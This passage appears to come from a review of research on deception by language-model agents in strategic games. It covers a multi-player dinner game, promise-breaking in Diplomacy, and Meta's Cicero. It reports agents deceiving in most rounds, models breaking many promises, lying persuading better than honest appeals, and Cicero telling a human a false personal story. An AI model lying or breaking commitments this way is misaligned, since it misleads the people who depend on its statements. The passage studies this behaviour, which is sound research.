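Shi and colleagues also had different models play together. In the dinner game, a player earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A lone Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 on average among four GPT-5.2 agents, who earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, while they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two treat them as cheap talk.

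The payoffs allow a check on this explanation. They imply that the GPT-5.2 and Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive meal, and that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. The GPT-5.2 agents deceived 79% of the time, so trust could explain Llama's losses to them. But the Claude agents deceived only 14% of the time, so Llama must often have ordered the cheap meal after most of them had truthfully announced the expensive one.

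Trust alone would not explain Llama's losses anyway. A player earns 3.8 more by ordering the expensive meal than the cheap one, whatever the others order, so a Believer who cared only about his own payoff would order it even if he believed every promise to order the cheap meal. Llama's losses therefore come at least partly from a willingness to cooperate, which Crawford's Believers don't have. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the published figures show Llama earning 2.85 more than GPT-5.2, which the trust explanation does not predict.

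The other models showed little sign of lying more because Llama was there. With one Llama agent in the group, four Claude agents deceived 14% to 26% of the time, depending on whether Llama spoke first or last. With one GPT-5.2 agent instead, they deceived 10% to 28% of the time. GPT-5.2 agents deceived somewhat more with Llama in the group (79% to 88%) than with Claude (66% to 76%), but they deceived most when all the agents were GPT-5.2. However, the agents addressed the whole group, so they could not tell a separate lie to the most trusting member.

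### Promises in Diplomacy

In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players negotiate in private and then submit their orders at the same time. They need allies to make progress, but only one of them can win, so each alliance mixes shared and opposed interests. Players can promise anything, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tracked the promises four language models made when each played France in eight games. One language model picked out the promises from the messages, and another judged whether the player's next orders kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between.

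Whether the models kept a promise depended more on the kind of promise than on which model made it. The four models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack and 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep the promises that restrict them least. But some of the broken promises may have been mistakes. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas support requires a particular valid order, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. In the main tests, the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

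A separate test measured how well lies worked. A model playing Turkey had to win over powers that all regarded it as an enemy, using an assigned method. Lying worked markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, but succeeded in only 11% of attempts. All the targets used the same small model, so other models might be harder or easier to persuade.

This research follows Meta's Cicero (2022), the first program to play *Diplomacy* well against people in ordinary English. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents in an online league. Cicero chose its moves and then generated messages that reflected them. *AI Deception* reports that Meta also trained it to send messages that accurately described the actions it expected to take. Meta based its claim that Cicero was largely honest on this link between its messages and its plans.

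Linking Cicero's messages to its planned moves still leaves room for broken promises, because a message can be true when Cicero sends it and become false when it finds a better move. According to *AI Deception*, Cicero, playing France, made a commitment that it never intended to keep. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with a human player. It also explained an absence from the game by mentioning a girlfriend. The girlfriend claim was false, but it was about the speaker rather than a planned move, so the link did nothing to prevent it. The broken agreement could be a changed plan. Only the commitment made as France would be a lie about a plan in Crawford's sense, if the paper is right about Cicero's intention. We can't tell whether it is from the messages and moves alone.

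Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, later compared Cicero with human players over two dozen games. They collected each player's intended orders before negotiation, extracted commitments from the messages with a language-processing program, and compared both with the final orders. The human players also marked messages they considered lies. Cicero won nearly every game but deceived and persuaded less than the humans did. The human players could reliably tell it was a machine.

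This is consistent with the critics' evidence, which showed that Cicero could mislead people but not that it did so unusually often. However, the comparison uses a broader notion of deception than Crawford's. Suppose Germany agrees to move to Sweden but then moves to Denmark to defend itself against France, without telling its partner. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception even if Germany was sincere when it agreed. They reason that the partner has acted on a false belief either way.

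Cicero does not seem to have won many games by talking. In 180 games between copies of the program, the most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, which count towards victory, and that gain could have been due to chance. By comparison, playing France rather than Russia gained a player 2.8 centres.

A player who receives a proposal can check it against the sender's interests. One method in *Should I Trust You?* (2025) has Cicero predict a player's orders while ignoring everything the player has said, then flags the player's proposals if they don't match the prediction. Cicero bases its predictions on what would make sense for that player on the board, so a mismatch is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove the player has a different plan. The method is still more selective than asking a language model whether each message is deceptive, which flagged nearly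 half of the messages.

### Does deeper reasoning predict lying?

Researchers have begun to estimate how many steps ahead language models reason. *CHBench* (2025) fits the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to language models' choices in games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) sets out the hypotheses that larger language models reason more deeply and that an agent reasons at the same level throughout a repeated game.

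Many standard games are poor tools for measuring depth of reasoning, because players at different levels choose the same action, as W1 and W3 do in the invasion game. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests four models, up to level 10, on games in which each level has its own action. It argues that measuring depth matters partly for safety, because an agent that reasons more deeply can exploit one that reasons less deeply.

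That holds for the buyer and the seller, but not in the invasion game, where each extra step of reasoning switches a Sender between lying and telling the truth. So a model's depth of reasoning would not be enough to predict how often it lies or gets fooled. We would also need to know whom it expected to face.

The nearest evidence comes from Taylor and Bergen, who found that models with better scores on reasoning tests tended to misstate their choices more often. The tests measured general reasoning, such as judging causes and working out who in a group was telling the truth, rather than strategic depth. The result could be because all the models expected the Receiver to believe them and the better ones were quicker to see the advantage of lying. Testing whether those models could also manage Kongming's double bluff would require Receivers who reliably take each message to mean its opposite,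 and none of these experiments used them.
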